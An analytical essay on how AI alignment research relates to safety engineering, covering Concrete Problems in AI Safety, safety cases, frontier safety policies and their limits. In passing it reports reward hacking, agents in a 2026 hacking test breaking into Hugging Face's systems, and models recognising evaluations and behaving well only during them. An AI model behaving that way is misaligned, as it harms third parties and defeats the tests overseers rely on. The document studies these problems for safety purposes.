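Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington published *The First Law of Robotics* in 1994, the same year as the oldest assurance paper that Silva Neto and colleagues found. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbidding robots to harm humans, and the two researchers asked how a planning program could obey it. Such a program searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal, and it may destroy something valuable on the way because nobody mentioned it in the goal. A program told to free up disk space, for example, might delete files its user still needs. Weld and Etzioni proposed letting users list conditions that the program must leave undisturbed, and others that it must restore when it finishes.

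Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, borrowed the engineers' vocabulary more openly. In 2011 he called for "AI safety engineering" as an alternative to giving machines ethics. He wanted systems that could prove they would stay safe even while improving themselves. Engineers who certify equipment such as railway signals don't face that problem, so his proposal was less like their work than its name suggested.

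In January 2015, many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The accompanying research priorities included verification and validity, which already concerned engineers.

A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned these general worries into problems that researchers could study with existing machine learning. The paper deals with accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts them by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or a correct one that is impractical to evaluate often. Or the objective may be fine, but the system learns from poor data or does damage while learning.

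The paper appeared as a preprint, so the counts by Silva Neto and colleagues omit it and much of the alignment research that followed.

### Five problems and an engineer's questions

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A safety engineer would ask different questions about the same robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What a safety engineer might ask |
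|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster route | What can it hit, and how hard? |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera, because it earns its reward when it sees no mess | Can the controller disable a sensor that a safety function needs? |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone, because asking about every object takes too long | How long can a mistake go unnoticed, and can anyone undo it? |
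| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Can covers on the outlets rule this out? |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | Where may people use it, and what stops them using it elsewhere? |

Amodei and colleagues want a robot that behaves well in situations nobody listed, because there are too many things it could break, such as a vase, to penalize each one separately. A safety engineer can change anything around the robot, including the outlets, but has to think of the hazard first. An outlet cover is cheap and reliable, but it doesn't stop the robot from breaking a vase.

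One version of the general approach penalizes the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the present state of the office and its state at the start. But the robot then loses reward whenever anyone else changes something, so it might put back every chair that people move. A better version compares the present state with the one the office would have reached if the robot had done nothing. This requires a definition of "nothing". If the robot is holding a heavy box, for example, going limp is dangerous. Engineers call this the problem of finding a safe state, and designers of fallback controllers had also struggled with it.

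Another idea is to penalize influence. Amodei and colleagues discuss a measure called empowerment, the most information, in bits, that a system's possible actions can carry about its future state. They point out that this measure can give absurd results. The choice of whether to press a button gives a robot only 1 bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off the power to a million homes. A robot has maximum empowerment if somebody writes down its every movement, although this harms no one. A severity rating from a hazard analysis would rank the power cut as worse because it is based on harm.

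Some of the proposed solutions were the same in both fields. Amodei and colleagues recommended methods that keep a system in states from which a known conservative controller can always return it to safety, as Gillula and Tomlin had done with their quadcopter. They also praised engineers for mathematically verifying an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but added that such work had hardly been applied to modern machine learning, where verification was often infeasible. The following year, Katz and colleagues verified properties of the ACAS Xu neural networks.

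### Why the groups seldom met

Safety engineers published at conferences such as SAFECOMP and wrote for assessors and regulators. Alignment researchers used preprints, machine learning conferences and online forums such as LessWrong. The two groups also worried about different harms. Engineers usually start with a particular machine that could injure people nearby. Many alignment researchers started with a possible future system, more capable than people, that could cause a catastrophe whatever its original purpose. Amodei and colleagues avoided such scenarios because they thought these led to speculation, but the cleaning robot they used as an example was imaginary and had no buyer, building or regulator.

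Even shared words had different meanings. A survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defined *AI safety* as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following "the operator's intentions". Of the machine learning researchers who answered, 68% wanted the field to give it higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The comparison is uncertain because the two surveys may have defined safety differently. A researcher could share this concern without having heard of a safety case. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a 2018 scheme by Ortega and Maini that has a category called "assurance". The category covers ways to understand and control a system, such as being able to turn it off, rather than the whole argument that the system is safe.

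Safety engineers object most to the emphasis on intentions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what people want a system to do, whereas safety engineers worry about the harm the system may cause even while doing it. In her example, a system requirement for a self-driving car could be that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

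Khlaaf concludes that alignment should not count as part of safety, which seems too strong. A model that pursues goals its designers did not intend can cause harm, so a hazard analysis should include that possibility. But alignment cannot replace the analysis, because aligning a model does not identify the hazards.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, follows the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and the organization around it. On this view, an AI model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, however reliable it is. Pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they have current measurements and training for sudden changes. A highly accurate face-recognition program can do serious harm if its owner uses it to persecute people.

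#### How separate were they?

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 and concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety research. The number of papers grew from 2016, as did the number on assurance. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, and only some papers discussed threats to human existence. Much of the rest dealt with adversarial examples, safe exploration or the inner workings of networks, which also appear in the assurance literature.

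This shows that the two fields shared topics, not that they worked together. The selection also made robustness prominent, because the three search terms were "safe", "robust" and "align". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose results applied only to one narrow area. That is reasonable for a review of general methods, but a safety case always concerns a particular system in a particular setting, so the rule would remove much of what engineers write. They acknowledge that they also left out the online forums where much of the alignment discussion takes place.

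There is more direct evidence of separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with matters such as discrimination and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the division is less clean than the collaboration figures suggest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that 75% of the ethics papers it examined never refer to AI safety.

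Roytburg and Miller covered twelve conferences, none of them on safety engineering, so their figures do not measure how often alignment researchers worked with engineers. An engineer who presented a safety case at SAFECOMP, for example, would not have appeared in their network. They chose conferences that are central to AI research or specialize in its safety and ethics, so the omission suggests that they did not see safety-engineering conferences as belonging to either group.

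### Real failures and the five problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. For safe exploration, they chose the Uber and Tesla crashes because both companies were using public roads to improve their systems. A person in each car could have taken over. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the safety features failed mainly because people did not engage with them, which no improvement to the learning algorithm would have fixed.

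The claim that inadequate safety culture was the official cause of the Uber crash goes slightly too far. The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed the contributing factors to the company's safety culture. This hardly weakens the argument, since both causes lie outside the algorithm.

For scalable oversight, they describe an IBM Watson system meant to recommend cancer treatment. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so the system relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. It also adapted badly to new discoveries. When regulators approved an important new drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors changed their guidelines, but four cases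 were too few to change the program's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

Their example of side effects is a competition in which Netflix released viewing records to outsiders to improve its recommendations. Subscribers sued over their privacy. The dispute arose from a decision people made that benefited the company at the possible expense of others, not from a program behaving unexpectedly. The paper by Amodei and colleagues has no category for such decisions.

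A defender could reply that Amodei and colleagues chose to limit their paper to accidents. They list privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse as separate problems and call research on them urgent. Raji and Dobbe also left out distributional shift, which describes the technical side of the two crashes better than safe exploration does, because neither car was trying out random manoeuvres to see what would happen. In June 2016, before the public knew about the Tesla crash, Amodei and colleagues warned that a check such as "does my visual system believe this route is clear?" could fail silently when the world differs from the training data.

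Engineers also have reason not to rely on older methods alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that software safety engineering assumes that people have explicitly programmed how a system controls its behaviour. An engineer who looked for hazards in the cleaning robot's code would find nothing about switching off the camera, because the robot would have learned to do that from its reward.

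Systems engineers have taken a middle position. Ellis and colleagues expect systems trained with alignment methods to behave better and perform better in tests than others, but they do not consider these methods sufficient for assurance, partly because researchers have mostly tried them on simulated agents instead of physical robots. A similar assessment of "Concrete Problems" seems fairest. The paper identified real ways that learning systems can fail, but its critics were right that preventing the next crash also requires examining the company, the operator and the road.

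### The safety case reaches general-purpose models

In 2023, AI companies began to adopt frontier safety policies, in which they commit to certain tests and safeguards as their models become more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and counts twelve such policies. These policies raised the question of how a company would show that its safeguards were good enough.

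Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed that developers should answer it as engineers do, with a structured argument. They distinguish four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it do so.
- Control: it might be able to, but measures around it would prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but would not.
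- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

An inability argument resembles the engineer's preferred approach of removing a hazard entirely, and a control argument resembles a safety envelope. The other two arguments have no close counterpart in a safety case for a valve, because a valve has no intentions to assess.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024, and its researchers wrote templates for particular arguments. One template is for arguing that a model cannot add to the danger of cyberattacks. The argument is that a model able to carry out a serious attack could also solve certain test tasks, so a model that fails those tasks cannot carry out the attack. The test results support only the claim that the model fails the tasks. The conclusion also depends on the tasks being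 easier than a real attack and on the testers having tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that one such template lacks this kind of link and connects evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Ibrahim Habli had earlier helped write AMLAS, the method for assuring machine learning in stages. He and his colleagues at York welcome the use of safety cases for general-purpose models but think alignment researchers have taken over the name and left out much of the safety-case method.

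Their main complaint is that the newer safety cases mostly concern a single decision, whether to release a finished model. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of many decisions during their design, not just because they passed their tests. For a language model, the earlier decisions might include leaving information about weapons out of the training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning would be harder to read. Clymer and colleagues did say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training, but their paper concentrates on release.

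An incident in July 2026 supports the engineers here. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the test was scored. This looks a lot like reward hacking, and it happened before release. A safety case limited to release would have covered the model's future customers but not Hugging Face, which its agents attacked during the test.

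Some alignment researchers distrust safety cases altogether. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Engineers have long called this danger "paper safety", meaning a document that merely confirms a decision already made. They try to prevent it by having the hazard analysis determine what the argument must cover, so that writers cannot start from the evidence that happens to look good.

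### Where the transfer strains

By definition, a safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, and a general-purpose model has neither. The same model may help one person write a poem and another choose a drug dose. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not "vehicles" in general. She proposes describing each application separately, including its users, the ways into the system, the people it could harm and the assets at risk. Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. An inability argument partly avoids the difficulty, because a model that cannot design a weapon cannot do so in any application. But the argument covers only that danger, and it fails once the model gains the ability.

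Developers also have no agreed list of hazards. A car engineer can start with decades of accident reports, while the most serious harms from a general-purpose model have mostly not happened yet. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in January 2025, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. Dobbe criticizes it for not explaining how the experts chose the risks or whether the list is complete. Lists also tend to reflect their authors' interests. Feakins and colleagues note that alignment researchers' safety cases often focus on catastrophes and so could leave out smaller, everyday harms.

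Failure rates are another weak point. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and all of them fail. By the 3/r rule, at 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the model answers 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is a similar attempt, that allows up to three successes a day. This estimate also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers, who can look for a method that works and then share it. In Khlaaf's example of a risk assessment for biased answers from a language model, the likelihood is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The ends of this range differ by a factor of 100, as do the limits for safety integrity levels 2 and 4.

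Without a standard for an acceptable error rate, developers often compare a system with what came before. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) discuss a program that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Nobody can be certain which bid deserves to win, so the program's developers might argue that it does no worse than the existing evaluators, although nobody ever certified those evaluators either. Lee and colleagues add that many applications depend on another company's language model, which that company may change without asking, so the safety case may describe a version that no longer exists.

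The least familiar difficulty is that a model may recognize when it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it was probably being tested.

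Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in use. If each test has a 1% chance of exposing a dangerous model, such a model has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, and passing them all would reduce the 10% to about 0.5%. But if a dangerous model recognizes every test and behaves well in it, it always passes, and the chance stays at 10% however many tests are run. Developers then need a different kind of evidence, for example from examining the model's internals or monitoring it in real use.

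### What companies and governments did

Much of what happened in 2025 and 2026 consisted of companies committing to what they would do, but a safety case also needs evidence about the system. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company will not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. This answers part of the engineers' complaint about timing. But an internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of its own board oversees the decision, whereas in aviation an outside authority can refuse approval.

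In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and that many workloads would remain paused until they met stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it was also holding back its largest planned training run of this kind until it had "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Because a pause costs money, it is stronger evidence than a promise that a company is serious, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. The phrase "more evidence" also doesn't specify which results were needed. A safety case written beforehand would do so, and others could then judge whether the company had obtained them.

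In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular Risk Reports, as described in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026). These could bring a company closer to a safety case, because a report on a particular model can contain test results and reasoning that others can challenge. But Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). An engineer would want both the reports and the pledge, because a safety case has little force if development continues whether or not the case shows that the system is safe.

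Some commitments are now backed by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company assesses risks under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. The Californian law targets catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. In most engineering safety cases, a single death would count as a serious failure. The framework also draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI risks in an organization. Khlaaf warns against confusing this kind of standard with a risk assessment of a particular system. A company can have well-run meetings, good records and clear responsibilities and still overlook a hazard.

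On 9 September 2026, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements in the United States that would depend on what a model can do. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

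An external auditor could make a difference, depending on the question the auditor has to answer. Checking whether a company followed its own policy is much easier than checking whether its model is acceptably safe, and a company with a weak policy can pass the easier audit. The accord also has no legal force, so a company could ignore a conclusion it disliked.

### Is this assurance?

There is a good case for using the word "assurance". McDermid and colleagues define it as justified confidence, which does not require a failure rate. UL 4600 and AMLAS do not set an acceptable failure rate for self-driving cars or pedestrian detectors either. Engineers of conventional software have never had failure rates like those for mechanical parts. Khlaaf explains that software fails because of design mistakes, not random wear, so engineers rely largely on rigorous development. A published argument,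 even an incomplete one, also lets critics find the missing step, as Feakins and colleagues did with the claim about cyberattacks.

Safety research can also be useful without resembling engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to limiting the field to work that applies the methods of safety engineering, because this would exclude other projects that could prevent harm. For instance, a safety case for a language model may depend on research into whether the model can tell when it is being tested, which has little precedent in safety cases for chemical plants.

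Critics argue that most safety cases for AI lack what made the older ones in other industries convincing. They rarely begin with hazards in a specific setting or cover the system's whole life, and often the company that wants to release the model decides whether the argument is good enough. Feakins and colleagues point out that people justify safety cases for AI by their success in other industries. That justification fails if AI developers adopt the name without the methods responsible for that success.

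Researchers in the two fields have at least begun to read each other's work. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), alignment research has widened to include system safety, partly in response to its critics. Dobbe, who had attacked the first *International AI Safety Report*, is listed as an informal reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

For now, "assurance" fits best where someone narrows a general-purpose model to one job. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, which a doctor checks and signs. The hospital can name the hazards, such as a wrong drug dose, and decide who has to catch them. If experts review 3,000 randomly chosen drafts and find no dangerous error, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains one, provided the experts miss nothing. It can then work out how many errors the doctors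 would have to catch. The result holds only for that hospital's letters and that version of the model, so the supplier would have to agree not to change the model without giving the hospital time to test again.
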